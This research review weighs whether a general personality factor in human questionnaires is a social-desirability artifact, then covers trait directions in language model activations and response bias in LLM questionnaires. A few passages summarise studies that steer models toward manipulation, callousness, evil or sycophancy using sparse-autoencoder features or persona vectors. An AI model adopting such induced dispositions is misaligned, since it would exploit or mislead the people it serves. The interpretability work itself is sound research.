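Bäckström, Björklund and Lindén (2009), in *Five-factor inventories have a major higher order factor related to social desirability*, analysed three standard Big Five questionnaires. A single factor related to social desirability accounted for almost all of the variance that the five traits shared. They then reworded the items of one questionnaire more neutrally, which made them much less socially desirable, but the answers still formed the same five traits. People who were less inclined to give socially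 desirable answers responded to both versions in much the same way, as expected if the rewording mainly removed an opportunity for self-praise.

Bäckström and Björklund later found that the general factor was robust in a standard questionnaire but unreliable in one with neutral items. When they made the neutral items evaluative again, the factor returned. Removing and restoring the evaluative wording gives much better evidence that it contributes to the factor than correlating the factor with a desirability scale does.

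The rewording doesn't require special skill. In *Social desirability in personality inventories: Symptoms, diagnosis and prescribed cure*, undergraduates following written instructions made the items less socially desirable while largely preserving the questionnaire's reliability and five-trait structure. Bäckström and Björklund nevertheless call the method "no miracle cure".

A neutral item may measure less of the trait, since someone can finish one task before starting another and still get very little done. *Criterion validity is maintained when items are evaluatively neutralized* compares how well an original questionnaire and its neutral version predicted three sets of behaviours. The two versions predicted them about equally well, although traits were less correlated with each other in the neutral version. This is reassuring but not decisive, because people rated their own behaviour.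 The original version was also more strongly related to how desirable each behaviour was, so part of its predictive power may have come from people describing themselves favourably in both the questionnaire and the behaviour ratings.

Bäckström and Björklund (2020), in *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales*, found little support for any higher-order factors in neutral questionnaires, which counts against alpha and beta as well as the general factor. They also found that the neutral scales related more specifically to life satisfaction and to people's overall evaluation of themselves. They suggest that with ordinary scales, nearly every trait can appear to predict an outcome because the trait and outcome questionnaires both encourage flattering answers. The same problem could explain some of the 0.85 correlation between the general factor and self-reported emotional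 intelligence.

Some questionnaire items are flattering because they mention competence. Bäckström, Björklund, Persson and Costa (2020) distinguished items about what people do from items about how well they do it, and both experts and laypeople could tell them apart. One general factor best described answers to the competence items, without separate links to the five traits. A questionnaire can therefore produce a general factor simply because its items for different traits all describe being good at something. Boddy and Joseph point to a similar problem in agent benchmarks, which they say mix agency with intelligence.

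### Separating description from praise

The psychologist Dean Peabody developed another approach in 1967. Instead of making words neutral, Peabody chose sets of four that separate what a word describes from whether it is a compliment:

| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | cautious | timid |
| Acts freely | bold | rash |

"Cautious" and "timid" describe similar behaviour but differ in evaluation. "Cautious" and "bold" are both compliments but describe opposite behaviour. Two scores can be calculated from ratings of all four words:

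description = (cautious + timid − bold − rash) / 4

evaluation = (cautious + bold − timid − rash) / 4

Suppose a manager rates an employee 6 out of 7 for "cautious", 3 for "timid", 5 for "bold" and 2 for "rash". The description score is 0.5, so the manager sees the employee as only slightly inclined to hold back. The evaluation score is 1.5, so the manager's opinion of the employee is clearly favourable. A researcher who had only the ratings for "cautious" and "bold" might conclude that caution and boldness go together, when both ratings are high because the manager likes the employee.

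When Peabody asked people to infer one trait from another, they relied mainly on the traits' descriptive meaning. Evaluation therefore needn't dominate every judgement about personality, even if it dominates the correlations between broad traits. The separation of description from evaluation is also imperfect, because "timid" suggests fear as well as restraint and so differs from "cautious" in more than how favourable it is.

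The method is especially well suited to a proposed axis from deferring to acting, because most words for either end are compliments or criticisms. A human judge reading transcripts might call the agent decisive after a good result and reckless after a bad one, even if it acted equally independently in both cases. If ratings of "decisive" and "reckless" rose together across agents, the judges would be describing independence, but if one rose as the other fell, they would mostly be expressing approval.

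Social desirability also has agentic and communal forms. People may exaggerate their status and abilities (egoistic bias) or their kindness and dutifulness (moralistic bias). In a study that separated these biases from real differences, the broad factor beta was related mostly to egoistic bias and the broad factor alpha to moralistic bias. Both factors also correlated with real differences on the agentic and communal dimensions. So even a measure that separates agency from general goodness may partly reflect a wish to appear agentic.

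### Similarity of meaning

In the 1970s, the anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade proposed a more radical explanation, the systematic distortion hypothesis. When people rate someone from memory, they often can't recall how frequently each behaviour occurred. According to the hypothesis, they fill the gaps with behaviours that seem similar in meaning. Someone who remembers a colleague as friendly may also "remember" the colleague as cheerful. The correlations in the ratings would then partly reflect how similar the words are in meaning, rather than how often the behaviours occurred together.

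Shweder and D'Andrade tested the idea by comparing three sets of correlations or similarities for the same behaviours. The first came from observers who recorded behaviour as it happened, the second from ratings made later from memory, and the third from people who judged only how similar the words were. The correlations among the ratings from memory were closer to the similarity judgements than to the correlations in the recorded behaviour.

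McCrae, Mõttus and colleagues later used a different design and found that rating errors can be highly organised. They subtracted other people's ratings from self-ratings in Estonian and Czech samples, which removes most of what both raters correctly see and leaves mainly biases and random error. A factor analysis of these differences recovered a structure much like the Big Five, rather than one evaluative factor or nothing interpretable. McCrae and Mõttus also note that even ratings of complete strangers produce the five factors.

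They estimate that rater bias accounts for 39% of the variance in the narrow scales within each Big Five trait, and actual traits for 42%. About 17 percentage points of the variance come from bias shared by all the scales within one broad trait, and the other 22 from bias specific to individual scales. A halo that covers every trait is therefore only one kind of bias, and a questionnaire without it could still contain a lot of error.

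The Big Five could still be real despite this evidence. The usual reply to Shweder and D'Andrade is that people may associate friendliness with cheerfulness because friendly people really are more cheerful. McCrae and Mõttus similarly argue that raters' assumptions resemble the structure of traits because people partly understand how traits go together. Similarity of meaning is a problem mainly when researchers treat a familiar, sensible-looking structure as proof that the ratings are accurate.

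### Desirability as substance

Supporters of the general factor can reasonably answer much of this evidence. If some people really are more socially effective, they will behave in ways others approve of, and their favourable descriptions of themselves will be accurate. We would then expect the general factor to correlate with social desirability, and removing desirability would remove part of the trait.

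Questionnaires that try to detect desirable answering have this difficulty. A calm person may agree truthfully with the item "I never lose my temper", and an irritable person may agree to look good. If both get the same desirability score, correcting for it lowers their calmness scores equally and penalises the honest answer. McCrae and Mõttus report that such corrections have had limited success and sometimes make scores less valid, because desirability scales almost always measure some real trait variance too. This limits what we can learn from studies in which the general factor still predicts an outcome after such a correction, because the correction may have removed too much of the trait, too little of the bias, or both.

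Neutral rewording doesn't settle the dispute over social effectiveness either, because both sides should expect the general factor to disappear from neutral questionnaires. If the factor consists of behaving in ways that others approve of, items that avoid approved behaviour can't measure it well. Bäckström and Björklund (2020) accept that evaluative items may be useful to an employer who wants the most productive applicant and doesn't need to know which trait made the difference.

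Peer ratings are more informative, since peers ought to notice social effectiveness. *Social desirability in personality inventories: The nature of the evaluative factor* found an evaluative factor in both self-ratings and peer ratings, but the two factors did not correlate, so people who described themselves very favourably were no more likely to be described that way by their peers. This is a serious problem for the social-effectiveness view.

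People's ratings of themselves may differ from other people's ratings of them because each rater sees something real that the other misses. People know their private feelings, while friends may notice habits that the person doesn't. The two kinds of rating predict different behaviours, and adding other people's ratings to self-ratings improves predictions of job performance. But McCrae and Mõttus report that two outside observers agree with each other no better than either agrees with the person. They should agree better if the disagreement came mainly from a division between inner and outer personality. Observers may see the person in different settings, such as home and work, so some of their disagreement could still reflect real differences in how the person behaves.

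Two studies support the social-effectiveness interpretation more directly. *Evidence for the general factor of personality as social-effectiveness* (2014) compared this interpretation with response bias and favoured social effectiveness. *The General Factor of Personality and daily social experiences*, by Pelt, van der Linden and colleagues, used diaries to relate the factor to people's everyday interactions. Diaries reduce memory errors, but the same people fill in the diary and the personality questionnaire, so a favourable view of themselves could affect both. The links with sales and arrests don't depend on self-description, so they are better evidence that the factor reflects something real, though not that it is a single trait.

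### Where the explanations make different predictions

The main tests are more useful in combination, because each explanation of the general factor predicts a different set of results:

| Possible source of the general factor | Do different traits correlate across raters? | Do those correlations last among people who know each other well? | Does the factor remain with neutral items? |
|---|---|---|---|
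| Each rater's own halo | No | No | No |
| Assumptions about which traits go together | Yes | They weaken | Perhaps |
| Items that reflect two traits | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless rewording separates the traits |
| Real social effectiveness | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |

In the data, different traits correlate weakly across raters, most of those correlations shrink as raters get to know the people they rate, and the general factor largely disappears when the items are neutral. Halo and mistaken assumptions together fit this pattern best. Social effectiveness could explain only the small part that raters still agree on.

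Items that reflect two traits could explain the same part. If a questionnaire counts enthusiasm only towards extraversion, friends who correctly notice agreeable people's enthusiasm will give them higher extraversion scores, and those scores will correlate with the people's own ratings of their agreeableness. Neither the friends nor the people they rate have made a mistake, so knowing each other longer won't remove the correlation.

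*Are Higher-Order Constructs in Evolutionary Psychology Attributable to Omitted Cross-Loading Bias?* (Richardson, Bates and colleagues, 2025) investigates this problem with models that let each item load on several traits. If an item reflects two traits but the model allows only one, the model has to attribute the extra correlation to a relation between the traits, which can produce a general factor. Checking for this requires answers to individual items, but the 2013 meta-analysis had only trait scores. Its remaining ω_h of 0.21 could therefore come from a weak general trait or from items like "enthusiastic" that belonged to two traits but that the questionnaires assigned to one.

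## Trait directions inside language models

Researchers who study people must infer traits from how people rate themselves and each other. With a language model, researchers can also examine the activations, where a general factor might appear as one dominant direction that many traits share. Method variance is still a problem, because researchers find trait directions by comparing prompts, and prompts for different traits can have something in common, just as one person's ratings of different traits all reflect that rater's attitude.

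### What contrastive prompts have in common

Suppose a researcher builds mean-difference vectors for five traits. One set of high-trait prompts asks for bold risks, another for never giving up, and so on. The requested behaviours differ, but all of these prompts may also pull the model away from its default manner, which is polite, cautious and helpful. A simple description of the vectors is

*v*ₜ = *s* + *u*ₜ,

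where *s* is the part that every contrast shares and *u*ₜ is specific to trait *t*.

If the specific parts are at right angles to *s* and to each other, the dot product of any two trait vectors is |*s*|². If they also have the same length |*u*|, every trait vector has a squared length of |*s*|² + |*u*|², so the cosine between any two traits is

|*s*|² / (|*s*|² + |*u*|²).

With |*s*| = 3 and |*u*| = 4, each vector has length 5 and the cosine between any two is 9/25, or 0.36. The formula for equal correlations then gives the first of five components 49% of the total, about as much as Musek found in personality questionnaires. In this example, the only link between the traits is the way the researcher wrote the prompts.

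Steering with any of these vectors at multiplier *α* also moves the activations by *α* times their shared component, *s*. If movement along *s* makes the model ask fewer questions, all five vectors will have that effect, and a table of side effects will seem to show a single disposition. The effect on behaviour would be real, but *s* might represent a confident tone or a departure from the assistant's manner, and be in every vector because the researcher put it there.

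Principal component analysis usually begins by subtracting the average vector. In the example above, where every trait contains the same amount of *s*, this removes *s* completely and leaves four equal components of 25% each. But the amounts may differ between traits. For example, prompts for conscientiousness might pull a model towards its default manner, and prompts for flippancy away from it. Some of *s* then survives the subtraction and may well become the first component. That component reflects differences in how much *s* the traits contain, rather than how much they all have in common.

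### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) studied how three open-weight models change when they play a character. They prompted each model to take on 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and leviathan, and asked the same 240 questions in every role. Another language model checked whether the answers expressed the role. The researchers then averaged the activations over the answers that passed to get a vector for each role.

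The first component of these vectors ran from fantastical characters to roles that resemble an ordinary AI assistant. The roles' positions on this component correlated above 0.92 between any two models. When a model was given no role, its activations were within about 3% of the full range from the assistant end. On the next nine components, these activations were well away from either end.

Lu and colleagues also computed this direction without a component analysis, by subtracting the average role vector from the model's default activations, and called the result the Assistant Axis. It comes close to measuring the shared part *s* directly for role-play prompts, because it captures what the roles have in common compared with no role at all. Its cosine with the first component exceeded 0.71 in the middle layer of every model.

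They then repeated the analysis with 240 traits, using pairs of prompts that encouraged or discouraged each one:

| Model | One end of the first trait component | Other end | Components needed for 70% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | methodical, calm, conscientious | edgy, whimsical, mercurial | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | calm, solemn, serious | mercurial, edgy, temperamental | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | diplomatic, supportive, conscientious | flippant, impulsive, visceral | 7 |

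The component runs roughly from conscientious to impulsive, and its pattern of traits correlates above 0.81 between every pair of models. One end describes what developers train an assistant to be and the other what they train it to avoid. This is what we would expect if trait prompts contain different amounts of *s*. A leading direction therefore exists in all three models, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained, since they need four to seven components to reach 70%. (The role vectors need 4, 8 and 19.)

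The leading direction also isn't an agency axis. In Gemma, the second component runs from "literal" and "concise" to "proactive" and "exploratory", and the third runs from "accommodating" to "dominant". Something like deferring versus acting is therefore present in Gemma, but as two lesser dimensions. The trait list mostly describes conversational style, so a list of agentic traits might change the order of the components.

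All of this is within-model variation, so the similar first components don't show that the models normally differ from one another along this dimension.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the role components come from pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. They found nearly the same components in the version of Gemma that had only been pretrained, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 for the first three. However, they gave that version answers written by the fully trained model, so the text already contained the differences between roles. This shows that pretraining is enough for a model to represent these differences, but not that the pretrained model would produce them.

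### 385 traits and human impressions

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's trait directions relate to each other as traits do in people's minds. The human data came from a website where 3.4 million volunteers rated fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. Two traits count as related if characters who score high on one tend to score high on the other.

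For the same traits, Geng and colleagues prompted Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct to respond to everyday situations as a character known for one end of a scale or the other. They then subtracted the average activations for one end from those for the other, which gave a vector for each of 385 traits. Both prompts in a pair ask the model to play a character, so any general effect of role-play should largely cancel out.

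The relations among the model's vectors closely matched those among the human ratings, with a correlation (Mantel *r*) of 0.77, or 0.71 after Geng and colleagues excluded near-synonyms. Two components accounted for most of the variance in the vectors. The first accounted for 37% and involved intellectual competence, with scales such as knowledgeable to ignorant and diligent to lazy. The second accounted for 22% and involved warmth, with scales such as friendly to unfriendly and forgiving to vengeful.

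Psychologists found the same two dimensions in human impressions in 1968 and described them as intellectual and social versions of good versus bad. Both dimensions are evaluative, so evaluation is prominent in this model too. A single good-to-bad direction halfway between them would capture the average of their variances, 29.5%, less than competence captures alone. Two evaluative dimensions therefore describe these vectors better than one general factor.

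The 385 vectors overlap considerably, although the average cosine between them was only 0.003. That average does not rule out a large shared component, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of which end of each scale counts as high. Changing a scale from "lazy to diligent" to "diligent to lazy" reverses the sign of all its cosines but leaves their squares unchanged. Geng and colleagues report a participation ratio (a measure of the effective number of dimensions) of 5.16. If the vectors have equal lengths, the average squared cosine is 1/5.16, so a typical cosine is about 0.44 in size.

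Some of the match with human impressions may come from the prompts. Geng and colleagues used the human ratings to choose five characters for each end of each scale. They filled the resulting 3,850 places with 877 characters, so the average character appeared more than four times. Traits that people see as related will tend to share characters, and this alone would make their vectors more similar. On 220 traits that they could test both ways, naming only the trait in the prompts lowered the Mantel *r* from 0.775 to 0.635, which is still far above chance. Shared characters may not explain the whole drop, because prompts without characters also failed more often to bring out unpleasant traits.

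The directions also apply to other text. Geng and colleagues took the model's activations for quotations from 256 characters that they had not used in the prompts and projected them onto the directions. The resulting profiles had a median correlation of 0.33 with the human ratings. But they studied only one model and did not steer it, so their evidence concerns how the model represents personality and not whether that representation affects its behaviour.

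### Different directions from the same activations

The number of dimensions researchers find can depend on how they extract them. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They then prompted the model with the resulting character descriptions and recorded its activations on ten ordinary questions.

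They computed two kinds of direction for each trait from these activations. Linear regression found the direction that best predicted the characters' scores, while singular-value decomposition, a relative of principal component analysis, found the direction of greatest variance without using the scores. The regression directions for different traits overlapped little. The singular-value directions tended to align with each other and were almost at right angles to the regression directions. So the same data could have supported a claim of five separate traits or of one dominant dimension, depending on the method.

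Frising and Balcells conclude that the direction of greatest variance in the model's activations contained no information about the traits, and it did not steer the model reliably. Interpreting this direction as a single trait dimension would therefore have been a mistake. Activations vary for many reasons, including the topic of the question, so the largest source of variation needn't have anything to do with personality.

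Regression directions for two traits can overlap little even when the traits are correlated, so low overlap is weaker evidence for separate traits than it seems. Suppose activations vary along one direction shared by both traits, with a variance of 4, and one direction specific to each trait, with a variance of 1. Each trait score is half the shared coordinate plus the trait's specific coordinate, so the two scores correlate at 0.5. The difference between the average activations of high and low scorers points along (2, 1, 0) for one trait and (2, 0, 1) for the other, with a cosine of 0.8. Regression divides each coordinate by its variance, which gives (0.5, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.2. Yap's nearly orthogonal agentic vectors also came from a regression, which may partly explain their low overlap.

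Noise would reduce the overlap further. Ten questionnaire items answered from 1 to 5 allow at most 41 different totals for a trait. Frising and Balcells averaged the activations of all characters with the same total, so they fitted thousands of regression weights to at most 41 points.

### Correlated Big Five directions

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, used average differences instead of regression and found much more overlap. They compared activations on responses with high and low levels of each Big Five trait. The resulting directions have these cosines:

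| | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.33 | | | |
| Extraversion | 0.25 | 0.04 | | |
| Neuroticism | −0.55 | −0.41 | −0.46 | |
| Openness | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.68 | −0.48 |

Agreeableness has a cosine of −0.55 with neuroticism and positive cosines with the other three traits. If neuroticism is reversed to give emotional stability, all ten cosines are positive and average 0.39. The first component, calculated without subtracting the average vector, accounts for 52% of the total, slightly more than in Musek's questionnaires. In the simple model of trait vectors, an average cosine of 0.39 would require a shared part about 0.8 times as long as the specific parts.

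The strongest link, between extraversion and openness, resembles Digman's beta factor. But the cosines between those two traits and the other three average 0.32, so the first component doesn't simply reflect two unrelated groups. Treating the cosines as correlations and assuming equal loadings on a general factor gives an ω_h of about 0.63, well above the average of 0.38 that Revelle and Wilt found for human personality data. This is the strongest evidence in these studies for a general factor in activations. However, Bhandari and colleagues tested five models and do not specify which one the cosines describe, so the evidence may come from a single model. The cosines may also partly reflect a pleasant tone shared by the high examples of desirable traits.

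Bhandari and colleagues also made the five directions perpendicular to one another, and steering became much weaker. They infer that traits rely on shared meanings that the model needs to respond coherently. A simpler explanation is geometric. Removing the overlap with extraversion leaves the openness direction with 73% of its original length, and removing its overlap with the other traits shortens it further. Even if researchers restore the length, the new vector points in a different direction. To test whether the overlap produced the stronger steering, they would have to steer with the overlap alone.

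Other studies separated traits without losing control over them. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes a method that trains the Big Five vectors one after another, accounting for how the earlier vectors changed the activations. The resulting vectors were nearly orthogonal, and the paper reports independent control of the traits. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) also recommends separating vectors before combining them.

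In the second paper, warmth and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) remained hard to separate because very few training examples were warm without being sycophantic, even though each example was supposed to show only one of the two. Calculations on the vectors cannot fully make up for missing examples. The same could happen with agentic traits if nearly every example of persistence also showed independence.

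*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) extracted directions for 20 behavioural tendencies drawn from several psychological inventories and found most of them largely separate, so strong overlap isn't inevitable when researchers examine many behaviours. The main exception was risk-taking in five areas of life, where the cosines between the directions ranged from 0.44 to 0.87. The method evidently can detect a common direction, which makes the low overlap elsewhere more informative. The exception also suggests that a narrow construct such as risk-taking may have a common direction even if agency as a whole does not.

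### A general factor in trait words

Language models could acquire an evaluative dimension just from how people use words. In *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, Cutler and Condon (2022) used language models to measure the similarity of 435 adjectives and compared the results with people's ratings of themselves and others on the same words. The first three factors matched those in the human data quite well, with congruence coefficients of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. Neuroticism and openness appeared only weakly.

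*The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language* (2025) looked specifically for a general factor, using three sets of trait words from earlier personality research. It reports a factor running from socially undesirable to socially desirable traits. This factor correlated at 0.86 with the general factor in one of the original sets of human ratings. The result held under different prompts and statistical methods.

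In this analysis, the way the words are used in ordinary text is enough to produce the factor, much as in Shweder and D'Andrade's systematic distortion hypothesis. Nobody rates a particular person, so the factor can't come from a rater's attitude to that person or from differences between the people rated. The usual reply to the hypothesis, which also applies here, is that "kind" and "reliable" may appear in similar contexts because kind people are often reliable. A language model trained on the text would learn the association whether or not kind people are often reliable.

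Researchers can still find either one dimension or five in the personality structure of language models, depending on how they analyse the data. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (2024) recorded the probability that language models assigned to each of 100 trait words as a description of a personal story's author. Five factors resembling the Big Five explained 74.3% of the variance. This doesn't contradict the general factor, because five distinguishable traits can still correlate.

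A researcher who writes steering prompts with trait words is using vocabulary that already has an evaluative dimension. Neutral wording, which has been used in human questionnaires, might reduce this problem, and Geng and colleagues partly tried it. They asked for scenarios in which neither response was more ethical or implied greater competence. Competence and warmth still dominated their vectors, but the prompts also named the ends of traits with words such as "knowledgeable" and "ignorant", which are evaluative in any scenario.

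### Separable antisocial features

If a model used one good-to-bad dimension to produce behaviour, pushing the model towards the bad end should make all kinds of antisocial behaviour more common. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) tested something close to this on Llama 3.3 70B. They studied the Dark Triad traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy), which share a callous willingness to exploit others.

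Berg and Lulla had the model respond to questionnaire items as a manipulative person and as a kind one. They then found the sparse-autoencoder features that best separated the two sets of responses, and amplified three whose labels were manipulation and control, disregard for societal expectations, and acting without consequences. They tested the model on 12 situations in which it rated how far it would behave badly, and on moral dilemmas in which harm would bring little benefit:

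| Features | Antisocial choices (1 to 5) | Dilemmas where the model accepted harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 20% |
| Manipulation and control | 1.57 | 30% |
| Disregard for expectations | 1.72 | 20% |
| No consequences | 1.70 | 36% |
| All three | 2.15 | 48% |
| All three, reversed | 1.33 | 40% |

The three features had partly different effects. The no-consequences feature increased aggression and callousness, while the manipulation feature increased exploitation but not aggression or callousness. None of the three affected the two situations about deception, one where the model could let a colleague take the blame and one where it could hide a car's defect from a buyer.

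Berg and Lulla also found no change in a game where the model could mislead another player. This is weak evidence, because the model's answers stayed the same even when a prompt told it to be deeply Machiavellian. The two deception situations are more informative. Under the same prompt, the average score across all 12 situations was 4.83 out of 5, which is possible only if both deception situations scored at least 3. These two situations could therefore have shown a change under steering, but they did not.

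Other results from the experiment are less convincing. The Cohen's *d* of 10.62 for antisocial choices comes from five nearly identical repetitions of the same test, and the actual change was 0.77 points on a five-point scale. Berg and Lulla describe this combined effect as greater than the sum of the separate effects, but the separate effects add up to 0.85 points, which is more than 0.77. The dilemma results are also odd, because harm became more acceptable in both the original and the reversed direction. The formulas for negative multipliers give only 4 percentage points for the part of the effect that reverses and 24 for the part that does not, so most of the change looks like disruption.

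Even so, the three features came from one contrast between good and bad behaviour and did not all do the same thing. A single vector built from that contrast would have combined them, and researchers could easily have taken it for one antisocial disposition. The same may be true of a vector for agency, though the evidence here comes from one model and very few test items.

### Whether the model uses the dimension

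An evaluative dimension in activations has two main interpretations. It may come from language and appear in trait vectors because the prompts and training examples contain it, but have little effect on behaviour. Or the model may use it to produce behaviour, which would make it a common cause of many traits. The dimension could still come from language in the second case, because a model could learn it from text and then rely on it.

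Lu and colleagues provide the best evidence that models use such a direction. Steering away from the assistant end of the axis made models more likely to identify as other characters, and stronger steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style. When they instead kept activations within a normal range along the axis, the models gave fewer harmful or bizarre responses without losing capabilities. Steering with the first principal component worked about as well as steering with the contrast between the assistant and the roles, so this dominant direction clearly influences behaviour, including whether a model keeps its usual identity. Lu and colleagues did not measure whether it changes how often an agent asks the user before acting.

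Directions learned from text early in training can also influence the finished model's behaviour. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour at many points in the training of OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and early ones still steered the finished model. The fact that a direction comes from language is therefore not a good reason to think it irrelevant to behaviour.

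But the four traits did not develop together. The evil vector reached full strength early, while the humorous vector had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. After pretraining, training on example conversations weakened impoliteness, but evil and sycophancy declined only when the developers trained the model on preferences between answers. A single good-to-bad dimension would not predict these differences.

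Undesirable traits also differ in how easily steering produces them. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, raised a model's carelessness score from 2.8 to 96.2 out of 100 with one vector, but a vector of the same kind raised self-interest only from 7.7 to 20.8. They attribute the smaller increase to safety training.

When steering one trait does affect another, the pattern only partly resembles human personality. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) steered the Big Five in a range of models and compared the side effects with Digman's two factors. Only 46% of the cases had the predicted sign, and no model matched every prediction. Agreeableness and conscientiousness moved together as predicted in ten models, but neuroticism and conscientiousness were related as predicted in only one.

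Overlap between directions does not fully account for side effects either. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports a test that removed from one behaviour's vector its component along another's. Steering with the remainder still produced the second behaviour, at rates of up to 60%, 70% and 80% in the three cases tested. This is consistent with a common cause in later processing. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that adding a random direction at right angles to a steering vector changed its effect by only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. If the added direction is as long as the vector, adding a separate one to each of two trait vectors would halve the cosine between them but barely change their effects.

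Some directions that match a trait's name mainly affect how a model describes itself. Berg and Lulla chose a second set of features by searching feature labels for words such as "narcissistic". Amplifying these features raised the model's Dark Triad questionnaire score from 2.56 to 2.96 but did not increase antisocial choices. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) similarly reports that the directions that change a model's self-reported risk-taking are separate from those that change its risky choices. Researchers who search for trait words may therefore find directions that affect self-description rather than behaviour.

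Language probably explains why evaluation is so prominent in these vectors and why different models have such similar leading components. Models also use at least one such dimension, the Assistant Axis, to produce behaviour. These findings do not show that agency is the dominant dimension, and the separate effects of individual traits are evidence against a single evaluative cause for all of them.

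An experiment on agentic traits could test the two interpretations more directly by splitting each trait's vector into a shared part *s* and a specific part *u*ₜ, then steering the model with each part alone. If *s* made the model ask fewer questions, use tools more, persist longer and take more risks, while each *u*ₜ affected only its own trait, *s* would be a good candidate for a common cause. If *s* changed only the model's tone, the overlap between the vectors would be an artifact of the prompts. If each *u*ₜ still affected all the traits, their common cause would have to be outside the shared direction.

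## Questionnaires given to language models

Questionnaires are the easiest way to compare many models, including closed ones, because researchers need only the models' answers. To find trait directions, researchers must be able to read a model's activations, and they study those models one at a time. In a questionnaire, the researcher typically shows the model a statement such as "I worry about things" and asks for a rating on a Likert scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). If models differ in a general level of agency, those with high self-ratings for independence should also have high self-ratings for persistence, boldness and readiness to use tools.

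Two artifacts could produce the same pattern. One is social desirability, as in human questionnaires. The other is response bias, a tendency to choose one end of a scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item says. They need different remedies, because reverse-keyed items, on which agreement indicates less of the trait, expose response bias but not social desirability.

### Agreeing with opposite statements

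In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) reported early evidence of response bias. Models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. On a five-point scale, their trait scores from forward-keyed items exceeded those from reverse-keyed items by 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The average gap for people is close to zero.

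A much larger study followed. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models on 29 instruments. Five were Big Five scales and 24 measured attitudes to risk, some through tasks such as choosing between lotteries. The analysis starts from a simple model of an answer. Respondent *i* answers item *j* with

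*x*ᵢⱼ = *m* + *k*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *m*) + *b*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢⱼ,

where *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ*ᵢ is the respondent's trait level, *b*ᵢ is the response bias and *ε*ᵢⱼ is random error. The key *k*ⱼ is 1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Averaging over many items removes most of the random error, so the respondent's average answers to forward and reverse-keyed items are

*F*ᵢ = *θ*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ and *R*ᵢ = 2*m* − *θ*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ.

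On a scale with a midpoint of 3, an anxious person with *θ* = 4 and no bias averages 4 on items such as "I worry about things" and 2 on reverse-keyed items such as "I keep my cool". A model with *θ* = 3 and a bias of *b* = 1 averages 4 on both kinds. A researcher who used only forward items would give the person and the model the same neuroticism score.

The trait has opposite signs in *F* and *R*, while the bias has the same sign in both. Across respondents, therefore,

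Cov(*F*, *R*) = σ_b² − σ_θ²,

where σ_b² and σ_θ² are the variances of the bias and the trait. If bias and trait are independent, *F* and *R* each have a variance of σ_b² + σ_θ². Their correlation *ρ* is then (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²), which rearranges to give the share of the variance that comes from bias:

σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_θ²) = (1 + *ρ*) / 2.

The questionnaire has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items for neuroticism. Among 20,993 people, the average answers to the two sets correlate at −0.82, so bias accounts for (1 − 0.82)/2, or 9%, of the variance. Among the 56 models, the correlation is +0.68 and bias accounts for 84%. Across all five traits, bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variance between models and 9% to 16% of the variance between people.

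Five of the models gave the same answer to every item. Leaving them out lowers the shares only to between 78% and 87%. Models' difficulty with negation doesn't explain the result either, because the result barely changed when Meyer and colleagues dropped the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation. Among the open models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger models were only slightly less biased. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, with about as much bias as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness and roughly twice as much on openness and extraversion. Some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement, so a trained habit of agreeing with users can't fully explain the bias.

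These percentages break down the differences between models, not any one model's answers. If developers trained every model to nearly the same personality, σ_θ² would be tiny and even a modest bias would account for most of the differences. Models could therefore still have dispositions, and Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that they don't. But a general factor across models can only reflect differences between them, and on these questionnaires those are mostly response bias.

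### Reverse-keyed items and apparent consistency

Researchers usually check a questionnaire by testing whether its items correlate. For language models, the result depends almost entirely on the share of reverse-keyed items. Across the 29 instruments, that share correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −0.41 in people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between the models' answers was 0.61 and Cronbach's alpha was 0.85 to 0.96, high enough that most psychologists would accept the scale as reliable. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero, and alpha was as low as −0.52. Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern when they put the questions in ten different ways.

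The tasks were no less prone to measurement artifacts than the self-descriptions. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that tends to choose B will look risk-seeking. Tests of agency can easily have the same flaw, for example if "ask the user" is always the first option.

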